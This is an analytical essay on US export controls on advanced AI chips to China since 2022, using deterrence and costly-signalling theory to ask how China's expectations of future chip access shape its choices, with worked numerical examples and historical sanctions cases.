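# Deterrence and signalling in chip export controls: do a rival's expectations of future access shape its choices?

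## Chip export controls since 2022 and the question they raise

Chip export controls are government rules that ban or require a licence for the sale of certain semiconductors, or the machines and know-how for making them, to particular countries or buyers. The United States has applied such rules to China's purchases of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips since October 2022. Two administrations have since tightened the rules several times. They also announced a worldwide version and dropped it days before companies had to comply, blocked one chip and allowed its sale again about three months later, and allowed sales of a stronger chip in return for a share of the proceeds. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

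These measures change what China can buy today, and they may also change what Chinese leaders and executives expect to be able to buy in three or five years. A government might wait if it expects supply to return. If it expects supply to end, it might build its own industry, stockpile while it can, put pressure on the supplier in other areas or, at the extreme, use force before it grows weaker. The question is whether expectations of future supply affect a rival's choices in these ways, separately from the effects of the supply itself. In the terms of sanctions research, the United States is the sender, the state that restricts supply, and China is the target.

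### The chips and the firms that can withhold them

An AI chip carries out far more simple calculations at once than an ordinary processor can. Training a large model (adjusting its billions of internal numbers using many examples) and running it both consist mostly of such calculations. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), each chip contains billions of transistors, only a few companies can make them, and they depend on high-bandwidth memory, a specialised component that is in short supply.

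Nvidia is the leading American exporter of these chips to China, and its product names recur throughout the dispute. The H100 and the somewhat more powerful H200 belong to an older generation, followed by Blackwell and then Vera Rubin, which Nvidia now sells. Nvidia built the H20, a cut-down relative of the H100, for the Chinese market to stay under the American limits of the time.

Neither Nvidia nor its American competitor AMD owns a chip factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes their best chips. Its scanners, the machines that print tiny patterns onto silicon wafers, come from the Dutch firm ASML, and other equipment comes from American companies and Japanese ones such as Tokyo Electron. ASML relies on German suppliers, and Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* names Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. Several of these stages have only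 one or two suppliers. Jake Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, put the American share of world semiconductor manufacturing at only about 10 percent. Washington's power to cut off China therefore depends on American designs, software and tools inside other countries' factories, and on the cooperation of a few allied governments.

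### How a licence rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the export control system, set out the October 2022 rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule added entry 3A090 for high-performance chips, and another entry for computers that contain them, to the list of controlled items. Anyone who wants to export a listed item to China, re-export it there from a third country, or transfer it between holders inside China must apply for a licence. BIS said it would review most applications with a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses them unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. It said it would review applications case by case for chipmaking tools bound for factories in China that American or allied companies own.

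The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to chips made abroad if the factory used certain American technology or software to make them. In practice, this covers the AI chips that TSMC produces. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that suppliers may not ship to without special permission. In October 2022 it widened the restrictions on 28 Chinese entities already on the list.

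BIS decides which chips count by their speed, measured mainly in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The remote-access rule of November 2026 applies above an aggregate of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure for H100s or H200s.

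According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its rules in October 2023 partly to stop companies such as Nvidia from selling chips designed to fall just below the control thresholds. It also extended the rules to overseas companies headquartered in China. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes new controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how chip factories and packaging firms should check who their real customers were.

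Licensing matters for expectations of future access because, while a ban stays in place until someone rewrites it, officials can open or close a licence channel by changing how they review applications. BIS did this in January 2026, when it moved from presumed refusal to case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. The chips stayed on the control list and still required a licence, but applicants had a much better chance of approval.

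### The measures, their purposes and their fate

| Rule | Stated purpose | Later fate |
|---|---|---|
| **7 October 2022.** Licences for advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking tools going to China | Limit China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, nuclear weapons development, intelligence and surveillance (Bureau of Industry and Security) | Remains the foundation of the system; BIS tightened it a year later |
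| **17 October 2023.** Lower thresholds, more countries, and Chinese-headquartered firms abroad | Reinforce the 2022 controls and close gaps in them | BIS revised and clarified it in 2024, and in 2026 asserted that it had covered rented computing all along |
| **2 December 2024.** High-bandwidth memory, more tools, more foreign-made goods | Delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry (Squire Patton Boggs) | The memory controls remain on the list |
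| **13 January 2025.** Worldwide licence rule, the "AI Diffusion Rule" | Spread American AI technology through secure channels and keep it from adversaries | In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the rule; it formally rescinded it in November 2026 |
| **April 2025.** Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Keep the chip out of Chinese supercomputers | The administration promised licences in July 2025 and in August agreed to grant them for 15 percent of the revenue |
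| **September 2025.** Restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Stop those companies from buying through firms they own | Washington shelved it under the October 2025 trade truce, which now runs to 10 January 2027 |
| **December 2025.** Sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds for the US government; licensing rule in January 2026 | Support American jobs and taxpayers without harm to national security | Commerce approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026 (Reuters); in November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping |
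| **16 November 2026.** Remote-access rule, in force from 19 November | Stop Chinese firms from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries | Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence; public comment runs to 19 January 2027 |

The worldwide rule of January 2025 would have had the widest reach. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) describes its tiers: 18 allies exempt, caps on exports to about 120 other countries, and no access for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply. A new president took office during that period, and just before the deadline of 15 May 2025 the agency told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, which arrived eighteen months later.

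In that interval, China got much of its access to the best American chips through the gap. According to Reuters, data centres multiplied in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent time on chips that they could not lawfully buy. Lawyers had some reason to think this was legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a firm providing computing capacity as a service ships nothing to the user and so falls outside the regulations. Officials were also worried about outright purchases, and in June 2026 they issued guidance on a suspected loophole. According to Stanciuc's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026), Chinese firms may have used it to buy Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries.

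The November 2026 rule closes most of the rental route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among several sites. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after the sale needs permission at that point. Exporters now also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027.

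According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS also now holds that supplying China with rented computing has been unlawful since October 2023, because a rule from that date barred exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. However a court would rule, a Chinese customer who built a business on the official guidance in 2024 has learned that the guidance did not bind the agency.

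The figure of 900,000 chips comes from licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026, and it counts approvals. Deliveries were evidently far smaller. President Donald Trump said of the H200 that Nvidia "didn't even sell that many", and *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) connects the company's halt in shipments with Beijing's own restrictions on imports. For most of 2026, then, the licence figures overstate what Chinese firms received, partly because of those restrictions.

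### What American officials say they want

Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, gave the clearest account of its logic in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said earlier policy had worked on a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed only to stay a couple of generations ahead and could sell what it had already surpassed. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". In April 2023 he described the policy as a "small yard and high fence", meaning tight protection for a short list of technologies. He rejected Beijing's phrase "technology blockade" and said the United States was not cutting off trade.

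The two speeches are compatible in principle, since the yard refers to how many technologies Washington restricts and the lead to how far ahead it tries to stay in them. A planner in Beijing could still draw quite different forecasts from them. If the yard stays small, a company that needs ordinary chips has little to fear. But the pursuit of the largest possible lead has no natural stopping point, and the Biden administration's rules of October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025 each added to the yard.

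Neither speech offered China a way to regain access. Sanctions researchers distinguish denial, which withholds a good to keep the target weaker whatever it does, from deterrence, which prevents an action by making the target expect a penalty for it. Deterrence through supply needs both a conditional threat (we will cut you off if you do this) and a matching assurance (we will keep selling if you do not). In the 2022 rule, BIS justified its controls by citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses and named no step that would lead to their removal, so the controls, at least as officials stated them, were denial.

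The same package did contain one small conditional threat. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets a timetable for responding when foreign governments block American inspectors from checking where goods end up. If a government stalls for 60 days, BIS puts the affected companies on a warning list, and after another 60 days it can move them to the Entity List. Companies that pass their checks come off the warning list, and BIS removed nine that day. In September 2022 Sullivan had also pointed to a much larger example, saying that the technology restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had shown that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries". He did not mention Taiwan, but readers in Beijing would almost certainly have seen the parallel.

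Trump has treated chips more as goods to bargain over. He opened H200 sales to China, at a price, after meeting President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. In Shenzhen in November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, he told Fox News that he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China in "two years or three years", because the company would have something better by then. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* quotes him calling the chips already sold "semi-obsolete" and predicting that Blackwell would be obsolete in another year. Selling China older chips once Nvidia has better ones is the sliding scale that Sullivan had renounced four years earlier.

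The remark is a weak promise because two to three years from the interview is November 2028 to November 2029, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. He himself added the qualification "if I were here". A Chinese buyer can still learn something from the remark about how this president thinks, and perhaps about the terms on which a like-minded successor would sell.

Congress has been moving to take the decision away from the president. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December 2026 that the last lawmaker needed had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a tracking mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad,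 and the Match Act would tighten limits on the tools that ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell. None of the three had become law by 5 December. If the first passes this month, its minimum term will end in about June 2028, before Trump's window would open, so its dates do not conflict with his remark, but it would have Congress decide rather than the president. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that Congress would be writing the controls into law, so that later presidents could no longer offer them as concessions in a deal.

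A year earlier, the same defence bill had included a milder measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying AI chips. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and it was left out of the final text. Anyone in Beijing who expected the same outcome in 2026 would have been wrong.

### Current access and expected access

Current access is what a buyer can obtain now, including which chips, how many, at what price and under what conditions. Expected access is the target's estimate of how likely it is to obtain the good in future, and on what terms. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did in November 2026. Within a week, Washington cut back the rental route, which reduced current access, and Trump suggested that a much better chip might be on sale before the end of the decade, which may have raised expected access for anyone who believed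 him. Two weeks later the defence bill pushed expectations the other way.

A small calculation shows why the difference could matter. Suppose a Chinese cloud company would lose 10 billion yuan if foreign chips stopped arriving in three years' time, and could avoid that loss by spending 2 billion yuan now to adapt its software to domestic chips. Let *p* be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that foreign supply continues. The expected loss from doing nothing is (1 − *p*) × 10 billion yuan, so a company that simply weighs averages will spend the money when

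(1 − *p*) × 10 > 2, that is, when *p* < 0.8.

Two such companies could have the same number of Nvidia chips in their data centres. One puts *p* at 0.9 and expects to lose 1 billion, so it keeps buying foreign chips. The other puts *p* at 0.5 and expects to lose 5 billion, so it pays for the substitute. Their current access is identical, and counting the chips shipped to China would not reveal any difference between them.

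Buyers also form expectations about the terms of sale. A chip may come with a 25 percent payment to the US Treasury, an audit of the customer and a location tracker, and a buyer who expects more such conditions may value the supply less even if it never stops.

### What a rival could do

A deterrent threat is meant to make the target refrain from some action, such as an attack on Taiwan, to keep its chip supply. This restraint makes sense only if the target has supply to lose and believes that restraint will preserve it. A country that expects to lose access anyway has no such reason to hold back.

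Hedging means buying foreign goods while paying to develop a replacement in case the supply stops, as the second company in the example does. China calls the national version self-reliance, the policy of replacing foreign technology with domestic technology. Stockpiling needs less time and less industry than hedging. It suits a buyer who can still purchase but expects to lose access soon, so it can raise sales just before a sender tightens controls. A stockpile of chips loses value faster than one of oil or grain, because newer generations overtake the chips within a few years.

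A country targeted by export controls may retaliate to make the sender reconsider them. China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals needed for many kinds of electronics and weapons. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Beijing placed sweeping controls on them a month after the American subsidiaries rule of September 2025, and both governments then shelved their measures. If a target expects such retaliation to work, it will expect more access to chips than the text of the American rules suggests.

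Military force is the gravest possible response and the hardest to judge. Taiwan, which Beijing claims, makes most of the world's best chips. A Chinese leader who believed that supply was about to end for good, leaving China relatively weaker, might have a motive to attack sooner, which is the logic of preventive war. The same leader might instead hold off, concluding that an invasion would wreck Taiwan's factories and end all remaining supply.

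The same expectation can lead to different responses. A rival that is pessimistic about supply can invest domestically, hoard or go to war, and one that is optimistic can be patient as easily as complacent.

### Why beliefs have to be inferred

Outsiders cannot observe what the Chinese leadership expects, and its public statements are poor evidence because they are also attempts to influence the dispute. If officials in Beijing say that the controls do not hurt, they may be confident, or they may hope to persuade Washington that the policy is pointless. Threats of countermeasures are ambiguous in the same way. Within China, the head of a cloud company, a planner in the industry ministry and a general may also hold different views of American reliability and act on them.

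Actions are better evidence of expectations than statements, but they can have several causes. An observer can infer that the company spending 2 billion yuan on domestic chips put *p* below 0.8 only by knowing both the loss it feared and the cost it faced. If the state pays 1.5 billion of the bill, the company's own cost falls to half a billion, and the investment makes sense at any *p* below 0.95. A firm that is almost sure of American supply would then invest as if it feared losing that supply. Chinese subsidies to industry long predate the 2022 rules, and BIS noted in the text of that year's rule that Beijing had already announced its intention to lead the world in AI by 2030. Some of the investment since then would have happened without any controls.

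Tighter rules reduce current supply and also worsen expectations of future access. A company that turns to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, the month after a new restriction may be reacting to a current shortage or to an expected one. The most useful cases are therefore those in which supply and expectations do not move together: a government threatens restrictions but never imposes them, a waiver restores supply but not trust, or a buyer declines chips that it is free to buy.

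Several kinds of evidence bear on the question. Theories of bargaining and trade set out which threats and promises a rational target should believe, and how it should act if it believes them. Records from Japan during the American embargo of 1940 and 1941 show leaders arguing in private about dwindling oil, which is closer to direct observation of belief than anything from present-day Beijing. The Western embargo on communist states during the Cold War ran for more than four decades, long enough to show how targets adapt to a restriction they expect to last. Statistical studies cover many disputes and use measurable proxies for expectations, such as whether a sender threatened sanctions before imposing them. Chinese companies' orders, stockpiles and investments give some indication of what they expect, as do the Chinese government's budgets, import rules and countermeasures. On the use of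 force against Taiwan, there is no outcome to examine, so the evidence is limited to forecasters' probabilities and players' choices in simulated crises.

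## What makes a threat or promise about supply believable

Deterrence through supply works only if Beijing believes both the threat to cut off chips and the promise to keep supplying them. Words alone will rarely convince it, since a bluffing government would say the same things. Most of the theory on how states make threats and promises credible comes from the study of war and nuclear weapons. It applies fairly well to trade, though the promise is harder to make believable than the threat.

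### The assurance inside a threat

The basic logic comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He distinguished brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or blocks something whatever the other side prefers. Coercion works by influencing the other side's choice, so the harm has to depend on what the victim does. The victim also has to know that he can avoid it, because a harm that is certain, even death, leaves him nothing to decide.

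In the next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it also implies "And if you stop I won't." He distinguished deterrence from compellence, a threat intended to make an adversary do something rather than refrain from it. Each day that nobody steps forward and nobody shoots confirms the assurance behind a deterrent threat, so the sender needs to do little else to make it believable. A compellent threat often begins with the harm already under way, so the sender has to promise to stop and to make no further demands if the adversary complies. Schelling thought this promise was hard to demonstrate in advance, except through a long record of keeping one's word.

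A government that still sells chips to a rival can try to deter an act by warning that it would end the sales. Each shipment supports the government's promise to keep selling if the rival refrains. Once the government has stopped selling, it can only offer to start again. Washington has been in that position towards China since 2022 with the best American AI chips.

Supply threats sometimes work. In June 1945, French forces occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Harry Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley, and Schelling records that the threat worked. The French depended completely on those supplies, and Truman made a single demand that anyone could check had been met. The French also had little reason to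 fear that an ally would keep the ban in place once they complied. Few of these conditions hold between Washington and Beijing.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

A costly signal is an act that shows intent because its drawbacks would deter a bluffer. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) sorts such acts into two kinds. Leaders tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, mainly from the anger of their own public. They sink costs by spending something at once that they cannot get back, such as by mobilising troops. Tying their hands gives leaders a new reason to carry out the threat later, while sunk costs don't affect that decision and serve only as evidence of how much the leader cares.

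An executive export rule is a weak commitment because the agency that wrote it can stop enforcing it, as BIS did with the worldwide rule in May 2025. A statute is a stronger one because the president cannot repeal it without Congress. It constrains a president more than the political embarrassment Fearon described, and is closer to Schelling's example of an army that burns the bridge behind it, so that the enemy no longer wonders whether the army would prefer to retreat.

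Statutes differ in how much they constrain a president. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act, as introduced in the House, would make the Commerce Department notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences, which Congress could then block by joint resolution. Because a president can veto a joint resolution, this procedure would be more likely to delay a determined president than to stop one. The ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips that Congress is now considering would leave the president much less discretion. All three bills in the package tighten controls, and none promises China supply in return for good behaviour.

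If the US government paid to dismantle a production line that makes a chip only for the Chinese market, it would be sending a sunk-cost signal. The money would be gone whether or not sales resumed, so a government that planned to reopen sales next spring would be unlikely to spend it. Dismantling the line would also tie the government's hands, because it would make resuming sales slower and more expensive. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that real cases usually mix the two mechanisms. This makes signals harder to interpret. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that bluffing can be rational when a military move both sinks costs and ties hands, whereas it is not in models where a move does only one. A planner in Beijing could reasonably treat a scrapped production line as strong evidence of American intent, but not as proof.

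Quek also tested signals in controlled experiments. Sunk costs and tied hands both made signals more credible when the cost was high, but low-cost signals of either kind were no more credible than free ones. If officials judge as the participants did, a low-cost threat or promise about chip supply will barely change a rival's expectations.

A government that binds itself by law to a restriction may also drive buyers away from its suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the American rules. He is arguing against the current chip bills, and he gives no estimate of how much business the law itself cost. The mechanism is still plausible,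 because buyers who believe a restriction is permanent have the strongest reason to design products that don't need the supplier.

### The assurance dilemma

The same things that make a threat more believable can make the promise of relief less believable. Reid Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, called this the assurance dilemma, and Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, developed it at book length. He notes that American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts, although the United States is usually much the stronger party. Pauly argues that targets often believe a threat and defy it anyway because they expect to suffer whatever they do. The common explanation is that they doubt the threat.

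He finds several reasons why a target might expect punishment even if it complies. The sender may be insincere. A sincere sender usually has several disputes with the target and uses one punishment for all of them, so conceding on one brings no relief. It also recruits partners at home and abroad, whose support strengthens the threat but who may keep punishing the target after the sender is satisfied. And a concession can reveal something, such as an undeclared laboratory, that leads the sender to demand more. A sincere sender can reduce these problems by tying each demand to its own punishment, keeping control over its partners, and showing the target how much the sender already knows.

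Each of these problems has a counterpart in the chip trade. The United States justified its 2022 rule on grounds of both military modernisation and human rights, so a Chinese concession on one would have left the other as a reason to keep the controls. A president who offers chips in return for restraint cannot promise that Congress will agree. If a Chinese data centre admits American inspectors, they may find evidence that is then used to blacklist it.

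Pauly tests the theory on four attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes. South Africa's is the closest to the chip case because it faced only economic pressure. Government documents from the 1970s and 1980s show that its leaders refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they expected sanctions to last as long as apartheid did. The Reagan administration tried to separate the nuclear issue from apartheid until Congress passed comprehensive anti-apartheid sanctions. The outgoing government later dismantled South Africa's bombs because it did not want a Black-majority government to inherit them.

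Iraq made more concessions at first. After the 1991 Gulf War it destroyed its programme and let inspectors in, though it disclosed only what it thought its opponents already knew. Over the decade, its leaders concluded that the sanctions would stay however much they complied. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he stopped cooperating. Pauly argues that the threat stopped working because nothing Iraq did seemed to affect what happened to it.

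Libya did strike a bargain, in 2003. Pauly found that when Muammar Qaddafi was more afraid, he asked for more assurance rather than surrendering, which challenges the usual account that credits the invasion of Iraq that year. The United States and Britain kept people who might derail the talks out of them. They also shared intelligence from the smuggling network that had supplied him, so he knew he would reveal little by confessing. In 2011, American and British air power helped to overthrow him.

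The 2015 agreement with Iran followed a similar course. The Obama administration separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy, and secured legislation that limited Congress's power to obstruct relief. Iran entered negotiations after the danger of an Israeli strike had receded, which does not fit the view that heavier threats produce concessions. In 2018 the Trump administration reimposed the sanctions.

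Iran also provides the best evidence against a strong version of the theory. In 2003, with American troops next door, it scaled back its weapons work although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly replies that the retreat was only partial, and that a target will gamble on a weak assurance if the threatened punishment is severe enough. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a concession without reassurance no longer counts against it. The four cases also concern demands to give something up, where assurance is hardest. They show that a credible threat can fail because the target doesn't believe complying will bring relief, but not how often this happens.

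Breaking a promise to one state can also make others doubt later promises. Pauly's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, quotes a North Korean vice foreign minister who said that her country had armed itself to avoid following in Libya's footsteps. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports evidence from survey experiments that a reputation for reneging on past bargains can weaken a state's later assurances.

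### The gap between two expectations

The theory reduces to a comparison. Let *r* be the access a target expects if it holds back from some act, and *d* the access it expects if it goes ahead. Let *V* be the value it places on secure supply, and *G* what it would gain from the act, after all other costs. The threat to supply deters when

(*r* − *d*) × *V* > *G*.

Suppose that Chinese leaders value secure supply at 100 and the act the controls are meant to deter at 40. Under a conditional policy, they see an 80 percent chance of obtaining advanced chips if they refrain and a 5 percent chance if they act. Acting would lose them 75 in expected value from supply and gain them 40, so they refrain. Under blanket denial, they see perhaps a 10 percent chance if they refrain, through smuggling or a change of policy, and the same 5 percent if they act. Acting would then lose them only 5 and still gain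 them 40, so they go ahead.

These figures are invented, but the arithmetic holds for others. Under blanket denial, a harsher threat can achieve almost nothing. Even if Washington made the cut-off after the act certain, the gap would widen only from 5 points to 10, whereas an assurance that raised *r* from 10 percent to 80 would widen it by 70 points. Denial and deterrence therefore conflict, because Washington cannot threaten to cut off chips that it already withholds when China behaves as it wishes.

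The assurance dilemma fits the same scheme. Suppose that under a loosely worded policy China expects 80 percent access if it refrains and 30 percent if it acts, because it doubts that Washington would stop sales. The gap is 50 points. Congress then makes the cut-off mandatory, but the debate convinces Beijing that legislators will find other grounds to stop sales even if China refrains. Expected access falls to 5 percent if China acts and 50 percent if it refrains. The threat is now far more credible, but the gap has shrunk to 45 points.

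A large gap can also fail to deter if *V*, the value of foreign supply, is small. If Chinese factories learn to make nearly adequate substitutes and foreign supply is worth only 30, a 75-point gap puts 22.5 at stake, which is too little to outweigh a gain of 40. Self-reliance therefore protects China from the threat even when China fully believes it.

### The case for judging denial by its own aim

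Defenders of the controls can argue that the aim was to give the United States a lead, not to deter China. Jake Sullivan wanted as large a lead as possible, and a lead is useful whatever Chinese leaders expect. On this view, the controls should be judged by how much computing power China lost, and critics who object to the lack of assurances misunderstand the policy's purpose.

Schelling observed that a jail can serve to confine criminals or to frighten people out of crime. A large number of prisoners counts as success for confinement but as failure for the threat of jail. By the same reasoning, a year in which a million American chips reach China is a failure of denial but could be a success of deterrence. Successful threats don't have to be carried out, a pattern the political scientist Daniel Drezner has also reported in sanctions disputes. Denial may also prevent a war if it leaves China's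 armed forces too weak to expect to win one. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, and it requires no promise of supply.

The reply succeeds against critics who fault the 2022 controls for lacking an assurance, because the controls never needed one. But expectations still matter. The capability China loses depends on how hard it works to replace what it cannot buy, and that effort depends partly on how long it expects the ban to last. A ban that China believes is permanent gives it the strongest reason to build substitutes, so even policymakers who want only denial have to account for this response. Denial also uses up only some of Washington's leverage, since Washington can still threaten to cut off access to finance and to goods that China continues to buy, such as older chips. But the chips it already withholds to deny capability cannot also serve as a threat in reserve.

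### How a sender can bind itself

A state that makes a threat or promise about chip supply has to make a credible commitment, a pledge that the other side believes it will keep when the time comes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that fear does not drive them to attack first. The paper is not about chip supply, but promises about supply have the same weakness, because the state must keep its word later, when breaking it may have become attractive.

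The table applies Quek's fourfold scheme, which adds two types of costly signal to Fearon's pair, to invented promises of chip supply. Instalment costs fall due in future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are payments that the signaller makes at once and can recover by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, only reducible costs raised credibility even when the costs were low.

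| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Possible form in the chip trade |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A contract that makes Washington compensate Chinese buyers if it cuts them off without the agreed cause |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever happens | Public money for a line that makes chips only for China |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever happens | A funded programme of repairs and software updates |
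| Reducible cost | At once, but it can recover the money | A deposit in a third country, returned as deliveries arrive |

In the simplest model that Patell and Guest build, the sender is either restrained or aggressive, and only the sender knows which. It makes a pledge, with a penalty *m* for breaking it, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival holds off, the sender gains its advantage and either keeps its word or exploits the rival, which is worth *V<sub>D</sub>* to an aggressive sender. An aggressive sender keeps its word only if *m* is at least as large as *V<sub>D</sub>*. Both kinds of sender are willing to make the pledge, so the rival can't learn from it which kind it faces. When the pledge works, it is because the penalty keeps an aggressive sender from exploiting the rival.

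Suppose Washington would gain 50 by cutting off China's chip supply in five years, even though China had kept its side of a bargain. A penalty of 10 for breaking its promise would not stop Washington, but a penalty of 60 would. In the model, sunk costs do not make a promise believable, because an aggressive sender has as much reason as a restrained one to incur them to be believed.

Two further difficulties apply to chips. Patell and Guest call one the power shift problem: a penalty that looks large today may look trivial once the sender has grown much stronger. In Pauly's example of power shifting after a trade deal, Hawaii signed an agreement with the United States in 1876, its sugar industry came to depend on American importers, and the United States used the renewal talks to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. A Chinese planner might refuse even a sincere offer of chips for fear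 that the United States would later exploit China's dependence. The other difficulty, type shift, is that a state's intentions change with its leaders. A promise from one president, such as Trump's remark about Blackwell chips, is weak evidence of what the next will do.

The firmest commitment in the paper is a foreclosure guarantee, an act that makes breaking the promise difficult or impossible. Delivering chips comes close to one, since Washington cannot easily recover a chip running in a Chinese data centre, unless the chip can be disabled remotely. But a perfect guarantee of supply would also remove the threat of cutting it off. A supplier can switch off rented computing within hours, which makes the threat to withdraw it strong but the promise to keep providing it weak. A sender that wanted to deter through supply would probably need to deliver enough to show good faith, while leaving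 enough undelivered that the target still has something to lose.

Automatic rules can make both threats and promises more believable. Patell and Guest point to the UN resolution that accompanied the 2015 Iran agreement, under which sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to continue relief. A chip version might renew licences by default and suspend them on a named event, such as an attack on Taiwan. They also consider housing American AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. The United States would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. They regard such schemes as speculative and far from anything Washington would accept today, and an aggressive state might retake its chips by force. But they argue that a rival needs only enough reassurance to keep it from drastic action. In the example above, China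 would hold back at any gap wider than 40 points.

Pauly suggests sanctions that expire on a set date, so that no politician has to vote to reward an adversary, and laws that let the president waive sanctions. In 2017, Congress instead restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia. A chip ban without a waiver would likewise make a president's promise to restore supply harder to believe, however well it kept chips from a rival.

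### What frequent reversals do to the signal

On one reading, Washington's habit of rewriting its chip rules weakens the link between China's conduct and its access. Suppose current policy gives China 80 percent access if it refrains and 5 percent if it does not. Beijing sees a 40 percent chance that Washington will rewrite the policy for domestic reasons, after which access will be 30 percent whatever China has done. Expected access is then 60 percent if China refrains (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30) and 15 percent if it does not (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30). The possibility of a rewrite reduces the gap from 75 percentage points to 45.

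The latest push in Congress for tighter export controls probably looks to Beijing like a product of American domestic politics. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The Chinese foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If Chinese leaders believe that denial, they will conclude that the tightening was not a response to anything they had done.

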